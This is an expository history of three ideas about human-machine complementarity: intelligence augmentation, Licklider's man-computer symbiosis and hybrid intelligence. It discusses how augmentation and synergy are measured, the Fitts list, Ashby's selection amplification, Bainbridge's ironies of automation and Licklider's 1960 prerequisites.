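# Intelligence augmentation, human-machine symbiosis and hybrid intelligence: a history of three ideas about how people and machines complement each other

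## The three ideas and how joint performance is judged

Intelligence augmentation, human-machine symbiosis and hybrid intelligence are three research traditions about what people and computers can do together. Each assumes that people and machines have different strengths, so together they can achieve more than a person alone. All three contrast with automation, in which the machine replaces the person. But they set different goals for the combination, and a system that succeeds by one tradition's standard can fail by another's.

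Intelligence augmentation (IA) is the programme of using machines, methods and training to make people better at intellectual work. It goes back to the 1950s, when it was called "intelligence amplification". Its best-known statement is in *Augmenting Human Intellect* by the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), who described the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems.

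Human-machine symbiosis is a close working partnership between a person and a computer in which each does what the other does badly. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) took the word from biology and contrasted the idea with automation, which he described as the "replacement of men". People would choose the goals and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

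Hybrid intelligence is a joint system of people and AI that should outperform either alone and in which each side learns from the other. Researchers used the phrase earlier, but later papers quote the wording of Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) in *Hybrid Intelligence*. They too distinguished their idea from automation. They observed that businesses mostly used AI either to take over tasks that a machine could solve alone or to supply predictions for a person to weigh. Hybrid intelligence would go further by deliberately dividing complex problems between people and programs.

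Recent research tends to treat the three ideas as parts of one subject. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) calls them "closely related paradigms" of complementarity, which means that two parties differ in ways that make them useful in combination. The grouping is reasonable, but Hemmer and colleagues also note that the aims differ. Intelligence augmentation requires only that the machine assist the person, whereas hybrid intelligence requires the pair to do better than the machine would alone. Complementarity doesn't guarantee a good result, because a person and a program may make different mistakes and still combine their answers badly. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the combination improves performance.

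### Augmentation and synergy

A full measurement needs three scores on the same task: one for the person alone, one for the AI alone and one for the person with the AI. Researchers derive two measures from them. Human augmentation is the gain over the unaided person:

augmentation = P(person with AI) − P(person alone)

Synergy is the gain over whichever party does better alone:

synergy = P(person with AI) − max[P(person alone), P(AI alone)]

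P stands for performance, which may be accuracy, rated quality or speed. When lower numbers are better, as with error rates or completion times, researchers reverse the sign so that a positive result always means an improvement. The score for the person alone is usually an average across many participants, so a pair can show synergy and still do worse than the most skilled individual in the study.

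The two terms come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. Other researchers, including Hemmer and colleagues, use "complementary team performance" for a pair that performs better than either member alone, so a tie with the better member does not count.

The formulas differ only in which solo score they subtract. When the person is better than the AI, both subtract the person's score, so augmentation and synergy are equal. When the AI is better, synergy is smaller than augmentation by the AI's lead over the person. A pair with positive synergy therefore always shows augmentation, but the reverse does not hold. The gap between the measures also widens as AI systems improve, if people's solo scores stay the same.

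Licklider predicted that the partnership would perform intellectual operations "much more effectively than man alone can perform them", which is a prediction of augmentation. No computer of 1960 could have done most of the scientific and technical thinking he had in mind, so a pair that outperformed the person would also have outperformed the computer. This may be why the early writers saw no need for two tests.

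### One interface, two tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. In one task, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and in another they identified bird species in photographs.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
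| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Augmentation was greater for the hotel reviews, with a gain of 14 points against 9 for the bird images, but only the bird images also showed synergy. On the reviews, a participant who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 73%, more than the average participant scored with the AI's help.

For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned 25 people to each combination of task and condition, and each person labelled 30 items. Some people worked without AI, and others saw the AI's answer for every item. A third group also saw a "behaviour description" on certain items. This was a short note on how often the AI was right on items of that type, or which two classes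 it confused.

No real AI produced the answers. The researchers fixed them in advance so that 22 of the 30 were correct, which gives the 73%, but told participants that the system was 90% accurate. They also clustered the errors, putting one among the 20 ordinary items and seven among the ten items of two difficult kinds. In the review task, the difficult kinds were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two pairs of similar species.

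The figures of 69% and 90% appear to belong to the people who also saw the behaviour descriptions, because on both tasks only that group did significantly better overall than people without AI. In the bird task, people without AI could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart fairly well, but people who saw only the AI's answers, which were mostly wrong for those woodpeckers, tended to accept them and did worse. Participants who also read the descriptions avoided this drop by relying on their own judgement for the woodpeckers, and they still benefited from the AI's accuracy on the other birds.

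On the hotel reviews, by contrast, participants did no better on the reviews that carried a warning. They improved on the ordinary reviews, where they followed the AI more often. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it. The information they needed to beat the AI was on the screen, but on average they did not use it. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on some kind of review, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten with warnings would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, which would have been clear synergy without any skill in spotting fakes.

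Vaccaro and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They suggest that people who are less accurate than the AI overall are also poor at deciding when to trust it, while people who are more accurate than the AI decide better. The contrast between reviews and birds fits this explanation. A third task in the same experiment, classifying satellite images, fits it less well. Unaided participants scored about 90%, far above the AI, but assistance made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the small room for improvement, since participants already noticed and corrected most of the AI's mistakes without any notes. People who are better than the AI therefore gain from its help only if it is right on enough of the items they get wrong.

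The bird result should also be treated with caution. The 95% confidence interval for the pair's gain over unaided people ran from 0 to 16 points, so the gain was barely statistically significant. Unaided people outperformed the AI on that task, so the evidence for synergy is as uncertain as the evidence for augmentation. The result also depends on the AI's accuracy, which the experimenters chose. Had the AI been 90% accurate, a joint score of 90% would not have shown synergy. A synergy result applies to particular people using a particular system on a particular task, and a better model can turn it negative even if the people perform as well as before.

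### Why the choice of test matters

The right measure depends on whether the AI may do the job alone. Vaccaro and colleagues regard augmentation as the appropriate measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's behaviour does not align with human values. Suppose a travel website must have a person decide every case of a suspected fake review. The person is right 69% of the time with the AI and 55% without it, so the AI is well worth having. If the website may let the AI decide alone, it can get 73% accuracy, and involving a person lowers accuracy by four points and adds wages. Vaccaro and colleagues think that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems have this second situation in mind, where they would just use the better of the two if the combination did not beat it.

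That argument holds to the extent that the score captures everything that matters, which a single accuracy figure often does not. In radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors can do far more harm than many ordinary ones. A person who slightly lowers the average but catches those errors may be worth keeping, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose measures for such cases that weight errors by their severity. Conversely, a pair that beats the AI by a single point has synergy in accuracy, but may not be worth using if it takes an hour of a specialist's time.

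Across the three traditions, whether a pair succeeds depends on the test used. The hotel-review pair meets the aim of intelligence augmentation, because people using the AI judged reviews better than people without it. It fails as hybrid intelligence, because it did worse than one of its members alone. The bird pair passes the test of synergy, but it is not hybrid intelligence in the full sense of Dellermann and colleagues, who require both sides to learn. The participants improved over the 30 images, but the AI could not, because the researchers had fixed its answers beforehand.

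Both measures miss some of what the traditions promised. Each subtracts a solo score, so the person must be able to attempt the task alone, and for synergy the AI must be able to as well. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out tasks that one or both parties can do only with the other's help. Engelbart, however, included the possibility of solving problems "that before seemed insoluble" among the benefits of augmentation. If a person could not even start on a problem before, the size of the gain has little meaning, although that gain may be the most valuable.

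Most experiments supply only the two scores needed for augmentation. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect experiments on people working with generative AI. By October 2026 the collection held 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Only 171 effects, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the 171 may not be typical of the others, because researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks and systems.

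Leaving out the AI's score when it works alone matters most where the AI is already far ahead of people. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, points out that better human performance does not by itself establish synergy. The strongest chess programs are much stronger than the machine that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An amateur who consults one will play far better than before, but the improvement doesn't show whether the amateur contributed anything.

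## Amplified selection and lists of what people and machines do best, before 1960

In *As We May Think*, the American engineer Vannevar Bush (1945) described a desk machine called the memex that would hold all of one person's books, records and letters. The owner could call up any document quickly and link it to others, saving a train of thought. Bush called it an "enlarged intimate supplement" to its owner's memory. The editor of *The Atlantic Monthly* wrote in an introduction to the essay that inventions had for years extended people's physical powers rather than their mental powers. The memex would have helped its owner find and remember things, but the owner would still have made all the decisions. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could take over some of those decisions.

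### Problem solving as selection

Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that solving a problem is mostly, and perhaps wholly, a matter of selection. Someone working out how many apples John has in his sack must pick one number out of all possible numbers, and a child asked to name an object must pick one word out of all words. If people do well on such tests by selecting well, then intellectual power may be the same as the power of "appropriate selection", in which case anything that amplifies selection also amplifies intelligence.

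Selection is measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two possibilities, and picking one option from N takes log₂ N bits. Picking one option from a million therefore takes about 20 bits, or twenty yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining options.

Repeated halving makes even enormous selections quick. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which on his figures meant choosing one from 10⁷³, a selection of about 243 bits. A device that checked a million atoms a second could not finish in any practical length of time. A device that could find out, once a second, which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would finish in just over four minutes. This method requires a test that works on a whole group at once.

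Several parties can share a selection. In Ashby's example, a husband rules out every car that costs £1,000 or more and his wife chooses from the rest. Their combined selection, measured in bits, can't exceed the sum of their separate selections. A two-bit selection followed by a three-bit one provides at most five bits, which isn't enough to pick out a single playing card from 52, because that takes 5.7 bits.

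The last step is to select a selector. Suppose a chemist has a million candidate compounds and 16 screening programs, only one of which suits her problem. Choosing the program takes four bits. The program then makes a 20-bit selection among the compounds, five times as large as hers. If she runs it on 50 such collections, her four-bit choice leads to 1,000 bits of selection. Ashby's own example was a water bath that needs 100 temperature corrections a day, each of one bit, or 36,500 bits over a year. If the owner can build a thermostat using 1,000 bits of selection, the amplification over that year is about 36-fold.

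Ashby explained where the extra bits come from by comparison with a crane. The driver only moves switches, while fuel lifts the load. Conservation of energy rules out getting more energy out than goes in, but it allows a small amount to control a large supply. Ashby's law of requisite variety similarly limits selection by requiring a controller to have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A thermostat overcomes its owner's limits because its designers and makers have already done some of the selecting, and it gets the temperature directly from the water, without the owner having to read it.

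The size of the amplification depends on what one counts. In an exercise Ashby set his readers, designing a penny stamp takes nearly 50,000 bits if someone has to set each of 15,000 printed dots to one of ten intensities, but fewer than two if the Queen picks one of three finished drawings. The measure applies only once somebody has laid out the options, which is often the hard part of a problem. The chemist's fivefold gain would shrink to twofold if she had to choose among 1,000 programs instead of 16.

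### Whose intelligence it is

The machine in such a pair can count as intelligent by Ashby's own test. He wrote that if a "talking Black Box" kept answering difficult problems correctly, we could hardly deny that it behaved as a highly intelligent person would. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, he argued that neither people nor computers can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

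Ashby's design for an intelligence amplifier had one part that generated possible answers and another that tested them. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* reported that he liked the remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers", which makes selecting the right ones the hard part. Krippendorff writes in *Intelligence Amplification*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, that people contribute their intelligence by building the machine and choosing the criterion for a good answer. A chess computer that only follows a programmer's list of good moves can be no better than the programmer, but one that generates moves and learns from its results can become better, even if the programmer doesn't know which moves it will consider.

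Ashby thought that a crane's designer is right to see no true amplification and that its user is right to see a great deal. The measures of augmentation and synergy differ in much the same way. The program augments the chemist, who does far better with it than without it. But there is no synergy during the search, because once she has chosen the program and the criterion, the program would do equally well without her. In this respect, Ashby's amplifier is closer to automation than one would expect from its name. Engelbart, who later took up Ashby's term, wanted the person to stay involved throughout.

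### The list of 1951

Ashby's theory measures how much a person delegates but gives a designer no way to choose which tasks to delegate. Psychologists had already faced that choice in air traffic control. In the summer of 1950 ten of them, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, planned a research programme for the US Air Navigation Development Board. They considered four roles for people in a future system. Automatic equipment could replace human operators entirely, people could monitor the equipment, they could perform a few critical functions themselves, or controllers could go on making most of the critical decisions with the help of better displays and computers.

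To help choose, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listed what each party did better:

| People | Machines of 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
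| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The original wording is just as brief, for example "Ability to reason inductively" and "Ability to perform repetitive, routine tasks". The chapter behind the list cites an experiment in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling an aircraft by its instruments; an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. It also notes that the human eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. Fitts and colleagues admitted that some of their other answers were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

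Designers used lists of this kind for function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. They would divide a job into functions and assign each one to whichever performed it better. In air traffic control, for example, a machine would check that no two aircraft have the same block of airspace, because that work is repetitive, while a person would handle an emergency unlike any they had met before, because it calls for judgement.

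The 1951 report was more careful than this procedure. Fitts and colleagues wanted people's jobs to be active and interesting, even if a machine could do some of the work. They noted that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose their manual skill. They also doubted that people could watch automatic equipment for long periods and then take over in an emergency, so they recommended that machines monitor people instead and block dangerous mistakes. Later critics of the "Fitts list" mostly addressed the comparison alone, without these conditions.

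### Objections to allocating by comparison

Jordan (1963), in *Allocation of Functions between Man and Machines in Automated Systems*, began by quoting two experienced specialists, Swain and Wohl, who had concluded that no adequate systematic way of allocating functions existed and that ten years of work had brought the field no closer to one. Jordan blamed the practice of comparing people with machines, which requires designers to describe what a person does in the terms used for machines. Once engineers have such a description, they can usually build a machine that does the job better, so the comparison tends to make the person redundant. Jordan thought designers should treat the two as complementary, because machines are more consistent than people but lack their flexibility.

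His conclusion is sounder than his argument for it, because two parties can take the same test and still be useful to each other if they fail on different items. In Cabrera and colleagues' bird experiment, people and the AI were scored on the same scale, and the people still gained from the AI's answers. Designers also can't work out who should do what just from knowing that the parties are complementary. That may be why the lists survived. Older and colleagues (1997) found that practitioners still used the Fitts list or its variants more than any other allocation technique. Some guidance did broaden the criteria, such as Usability BoK's *Function Allocation*, a reference entry for designers that includes costs, human values and whether people want to perform the function.

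The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked what happens to the operator afterwards. Designers who think operators unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave people with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". What remains is an arbitrary collection of duties. Typically the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails, and Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly:

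- Manual skill fades without practice. A formerly expert operator may take over as a beginner, just when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.
- Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time to do so.
- Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
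- If the computer is there because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

Bainbridge also cited a study by Ephrath (1980) in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Later researchers would call this negative augmentation. She agreed with other writers that assigning people and machines the tasks each does best was "no longer sufficient", because it left out how the two would work together and how the operator would stay skilled and motivated. Her remedies included a short period of manual control in each shift and practice on simulators. She accepted that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds.

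Much of this supports the 1951 report and counts against the method later named after Fitts. Like Bainbridge, Fitts and colleagues drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments when they warned against using people as monitors. Bainbridge went further and showed that the problem gets worse as automation improves. The most successful systems seldom need human intervention, so their operators get the least practice and may need the most expensive training.

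In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave the others unchanged. They argued that automation "transforms human practice", so people have to adapt their skills and routines. For example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995 after its satellite receiver lost its antenna signal and switched to estimated positions. For more than a day, the officers failed to notice that the ship was drifting off course. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstructed the accident from the crew's point of view to show how automation had shaped what they believed and did. The officers no longer had to find the ship's position themselves, but they now had to detect when the equipment was wrong.

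Fitts and colleagues had seen a smaller case of the same thing. Most control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, and assistants could no longer see what the controller was doing. They therefore learned less on the job, which no list of relative abilities would have predicted, and the authorities thought they might have to open special schools.

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can "get along together". That is a better question, but designers still have to assign each task to a person or a machine, and the question doesn't tell them how. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) judged that researchers had made little progress on allocation in more than 60 years. Comparing abilities can still give designers a first draft of the allocation, as long as they then test how people work with the finished system.

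### Which entries AI has overtaken

By December 2026 machines had overtaken people in most of the abilities the list credited to humans, at least as Fitts and colleagues worded them. Machines got better at detecting faint signals more through improved sensors than through AI, and some instruments now register single particles of light. AI was responsible for the gains in pattern perception. Image-recognition software now routinely handles the 1951 example, recognising one's own car from any angle, in any light and under varying amounts of dust. Databases store far more than anyone can remember, and language models can retrieve relevant facts from an ordinary question, although they sometimes invent them.

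Machines now have the advantage in induction too. Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason from particular cases to a general rule, but machine learning does that. Their example, the original idea behind Einstein's theory, sets a much higher standard than the list entry itself. To illustrate human flexibility, they asked readers to think how many ways the paragraph they were reading could be written. A language model can now produce as many versions as anyone wants, and AI agents can try another approach when one fails. People keep more of an advantage in improvised physical work.

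Fitts and colleagues had assumed that a machine would try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. Ashby's theory explains why that assumption failed. The designer need not supply all the selection if the environment supplies some of it, as the training data do in machine learning. Jordan's argument needs a similar correction, because engineers could build machines to recognise a face or a car without first describing how people do it.

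Judgement is the hardest entry to assign to people or machines. Fitts and colleagues meant the ability to apply past experience to a situation that doesn't quite match it, and AI systems now do this in many fields. Whether they do it better than people depends on the task, so a general list can't settle the question. The machine column has also become a less reliable description of AI. A language model may give different answers to the same question or make arithmetic errors, so developers often let it use conventional software for exact calculation.

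The warning about monitoring has held up better than the list because it is based on the limits of human attention. As machines take over more of the tasks listed as human strengths, people are increasingly left to supervise the machines, the role Fitts and colleagues thought suited them least.

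## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis, 1960

In the late 1950s the US Air Force was bringing into service the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which linked radars to computers that located enemy bombers and helped officers direct fighters against them. Its planners had wanted it to be almost fully automatic, but they had to add many human operators for tasks the computers could not handle. Licklider, who studied hearing, had worked as a psychologist at the laboratory that developed SAGE. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, a history based on Licklider's papers, quotes a 1958 report in which he complained that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine". He was already using the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" for what he wanted instead, and he explained it fully in his 1960 paper.

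Licklider began with the example of the fig tree, which can't reproduce without the insect *Blastophaga*, its only pollinator. The insect in turn depends on the tree for food, since its larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig. He took his definition of symbiosis from a dictionary: "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms".

Licklider thought that no person and computer yet worked together in this way. In what J. D. North of the aircraft maker Boulton Paul had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplied all the initiative and direction, and the machine merely extended an arm or an eye. In automation, by contrast, engineers set out to replace people and kept some on to do whatever they had failed to automate. Licklider suggested that North might call the results "humanly extended machines". Bainbridge later found the same leftover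 jobs in industrial plants.

### Formulating problems and thinking in real time

Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them. A programmer in 1960 had to plan for every alternative, and if an unforeseen one arose, the computation stopped until somebody extended the program. But people often don't understand a problem well enough to plan for everything. Licklider thought they would do better by trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in their reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution.

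His other aim was to make computers useful for thinking that has to keep pace with events. He imagined a commander directing a battle with the computing service of the time. The commander formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. By the time it prints 20 feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic to test by simulation, the battle is long over.

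Licklider had met such delays in his own research. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he recalled running a model on an analogue computer, which solved it 30 times a second while he turned knobs and watched the result change. His first digital computer took two and a half days to run the same model and made mistakes. Trial and error is hardly possible at that speed, so the first aim depended on the second.

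### The self-study of 1957

All this assumed that researchers spent much of their time on work a computer could do. Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking, like those that time each step of a factory job. He found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during his own working hours. He soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records, so he made them less detailed than he had planned.

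Licklider spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the relationships at once when the graphs were finished. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but each had defined or measured the ratio of speech to noise differently. He needed several hours of calculation to make the results comparable, then learned what he needed from them in a few seconds. He also admitted that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take.

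A sample of one can show that clerical work can take up most of a working life, but not how common this is. Licklider called the sampling inadequate and wrote that he hoped his pattern was not typical but feared it was. He also decided what counted as thinking, and gave no breakdown of the hours that would let readers apply a different definition. Later accounts have made the figure sound more authoritative. *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, a memoir by his MIT colleague Fano, calls the exercise "a detailed and lengthy analysis", whereas Licklider described it in his heading as "preliminary and informal".

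Even if the 85% figure is right, a computer that did all of Licklider's clerical work instantly would have let him do at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as much of the same work, because the remaining 15% would take as long as before. If it only halved the clerical time, he could have done about 1.7 times as much. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had expected computers to multiply productivity by two or three, or even "by four or ten". A tenfold gain would require the computer to speed up the thinking too, or to let people attempt better problems.

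Some preparation may also be part of the thinking. Fano, drawing on a later paper by Licklider, writes that building a model by trial and error gives insight into how its structure affects its behaviour. A researcher who received the finished model from a computer might miss some of that insight. This is probably why Licklider wanted the computer to take part in the trial and error, with the person still directing the work.

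### Who does what

Like Fitts and colleagues, Licklider compared the abilities of people and machines. He wrote that people are "noisy, narrow-band devices", but they do many things in parallel and can change their plans when they learn something new. Computers are fast and accurate but perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time, and they follow their programs. He also described how work would pass back and forth between the two.

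Licklider expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years". They would ask questions, form hypotheses, think of possible mechanisms and remember relevant earlier work, if only roughly. They would also choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data. It would calculate, simulate, plot graphs and retrieve information, and it would make simple evaluations of possible actions when there was enough evidence for statistical analysis. In the speech problem, Licklider would have picked the six experiments and said what he wanted to compare. The computer would have converted the measurements and drawn the curves, and he would have decided what they meant.

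He also assigned very improbable situations to people, because the combined probability of such situations is often too large to neglect. Suppose that a system can fail in 1,000 unrelated ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day. The chance of at least one happening that day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Bainbridge's objection to leaving people with rare failures applies here too, but less strongly, because Licklider's users would work on the problem throughout instead of watching a display until something went wrong.

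Licklider meant the division of work to be flexible. He expected human and computer contributions to blend in many operations, for instance when the person and the computer both supplied relevant precedents and the computer suggested an action that matched the person's own judgement. In an unpublished 1957 manuscript that Kita quotes, Licklider saw "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to what at first appeared to be its zone.

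*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) credits the 1960 paper with predicting that human-computer partnerships would outperform both people and computers alone. The 1960 paper promised only augmentation, but Licklider had predicted synergy in his 1957 manuscript, which described a "more effective system than either the human or the mechanical parts alone". Researchers did not measure synergy under that name until decades later.

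### What the partnership required

The equipment did not exist in 1960, and Licklider listed what would have to change. Most of it has.

| Prerequisite | Position in 1960 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | A large computer was too fast and too costly to serve one person | Met; most users also have computers of their own |
| Memory capacity | Billions of bits would cost billions of dollars | Met; a phone with 128 gigabytes holds about a trillion bits |
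| Memory organisation | Computers needed faster retrieval, by name and by pattern | Met by indexes, databases and search engines |
| Language | Programmers had to specify each step | Largely met; language models accept goals in ordinary words but sometimes misunderstand them |
| Input and output | Most computers offered little better than an electric typewriter | Met by touch screens, large displays and speech recognition |

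Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once by giving each a small part of its time. According to Kita, the experimental system that Licklider and his colleagues built served two users at first and later five. Licklider imagined "thinking centers" that would combine such computers with the functions of a library, and a network to connect them. But Kita points out that early time-sharing systems could not support intensive use of graphic displays, which Licklider also considered a prerequisite for symbiosis.

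Licklider's estimate for memory was too cautious. He thought computers would store references and numerical data, while the papers themselves stayed in print. His caution was sensible at the time. When his group studied the future of libraries soon afterwards, its computer had room for only about three short technical articles.

Licklider recommended finding information with a trie, a data structure that his colleague Edward Fredkin had devised. A trie stores a word as a chain of pointers, one for each letter. To find "man", the computer follows the pointer for *m* to a second set of cells, the pointer for *a* to a third, and the pointer for *n* to a fourth. There, a marker shows that the word is complete and leads to the stored information. "Many" shares the first three pointers and adds one. A search takes one step per letter, however many words the memory holds. A user who failed to find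 "Egan, J. P." could go back a step or two and see "Egan, James". Programmers still use tries, for example to complete words as people type.

Licklider thought that language might be the most serious obstacle. People usually instruct each other by giving a goal and a way of knowing when it has been reached, but computers had to be told what steps to take. A traveler from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't set out with every turn written down. Licklider saw two ways to give computers goals. Programs might learn to work out their own procedures, or users might string together ready-made routines by name, like words. AI agents now do both, since they can take a goal in plain English and choose which existing programs to run.

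Reliable recognition of ordinary speech took decades, longer than Licklider had hoped. In 1960, laboratories could already recognise spoken digits with 98% accuracy. Licklider wanted a vocabulary of about 2,000 words and reported that several organisations would gladly try to build such a recogniser in five years. Speech recognition was of interest partly because nobody could expect a general or a company president to stop work and learn to type.

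Computers' progress with language has made Licklider's division of labour less clear. A program that can work out its own steps towards a goal must do some of the formulating that he reserved for people. *Synthetic Expertise* (2022) similarly observes that his machines only did preparatory work for human thinking, while newer AI is becoming able to do some of the thinking itself. That slightly understates his plans, because he also wanted the computer to find flaws in the user's reasoning.

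### Whether the need is mutual

The fig tree and its insect each depend on the other to survive or reproduce. The computer in Licklider's partnership has no such needs, and the person gets all the benefit. *Modern Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (2021) argues for this reason that ordinary software is not symbiotic. A phone's messaging program, for example, gets nothing from the person using it, because it works just as its developer designed it. The paper proposes machine learning as the way to real symbiosis. Learning programs do improve with data from their users, but it is doubtful that better performance benefits a program the way food benefits an insect.

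Biologists use "symbiosis" more broadly than Licklider's fig tree example suggests. According to *Human Computer Symbiosis* (2016), the term also includes parasitism and commensalism, in which one species gains and the other is unaffected. Commensalism describes a person with a computer better than the fig tree example does, but it lacks the interdependence that Licklider admired.

A literal symbiosis between people and machines would require much more than Licklider had in mind. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a person and an AI could become a new kind of evolutionary individual only if offspring inherited the interactions that affect fitness. This could happen if parents' AI devices copied their algorithms to their children's devices.

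His analogy makes more sense if the person and the computer need each other to do the task. The computer needs a person to supply the goal and fill gaps in its program, and the person needs the computer to do the calculations in time. Researchers can test for this kind of dependence by measuring synergy.

Licklider expected people and computers to depend on each other, but not as equals. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes Licklider's vision as a "co-equal partnership" and contrasts it with Engelbart's view of the computer as a tool. This reading has some support, since Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose skills supplemented their own. But he also wrote that the computer would have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis, pattern-matching and recognising what is relevant, and people would also choose the goals and judge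 the results.

### A partnership for an interim

Licklider did not expect this arrangement to last. He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered their own. A program by the computer scientist Herbert Gelernter was already proving geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar errors. Licklider avoided arguing with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence by conceding that machines would dominate in the distant future, and he proposed symbiosis for the years before then.

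Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, although the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in intellectual history. According to Kita's account, he took part in the 1958 study and presented a forecast of 10 to 20 years on its behalf, so the estimate was not independent of him.

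The forecast also helped Licklider make his case. Kita writes that in 1961 the Air Force might have supported any of three research programmes, symbiosis, artificial intelligence or bionics, and that Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical. But he seems to have believed the forecast. He told Aspray and Norberg that the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tended to see interaction with computers as a convenient way to write AI programs. He expected a considerable interval before machines took over, during which working with the computer would be "of the essence".

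Treating symbiosis as an interim conflicts with the analogy, because the fig tree will always need its insect. It also makes the division of labour provisional. People would form the hypotheses because they did it better than the machines of 1960, but by Licklider's own reasoning, machines should take over that task if they became better at it. His range of 10 to 500 years is too wide to be much of a prediction, and people still dispute whether the interim is now ending. The definite date of 1980 was wrong, since machines then still depended on people for most intellectual work.

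### From one user to a network

The 1960 paper is mostly about one person at one computer, though it also describes a wall display for teams. Licklider discussed groups more fully in a 1968 paper with Robert Taylor, who was then at the Pentagon's research agency. *The Computer as a Communication Device*, reprinted in Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990), opens with the prediction that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face.

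In 1968 Licklider and Robert Taylor defined communication as "cooperative modeling". Each person at a project meeting has a mental model of the project's aims and progress, which nobody else can inspect and which serves its owner's hopes "more faithfully than it serves reason". A diagram that everyone can see and change lets them compare their models and find where they disagree. A computer can also run the model, so that the group sees what follows from the model's assumptions. Licklider's 1960 paper had proposed that the computer help one person formulate a problem, and now it would also help several people agree on a formulation.

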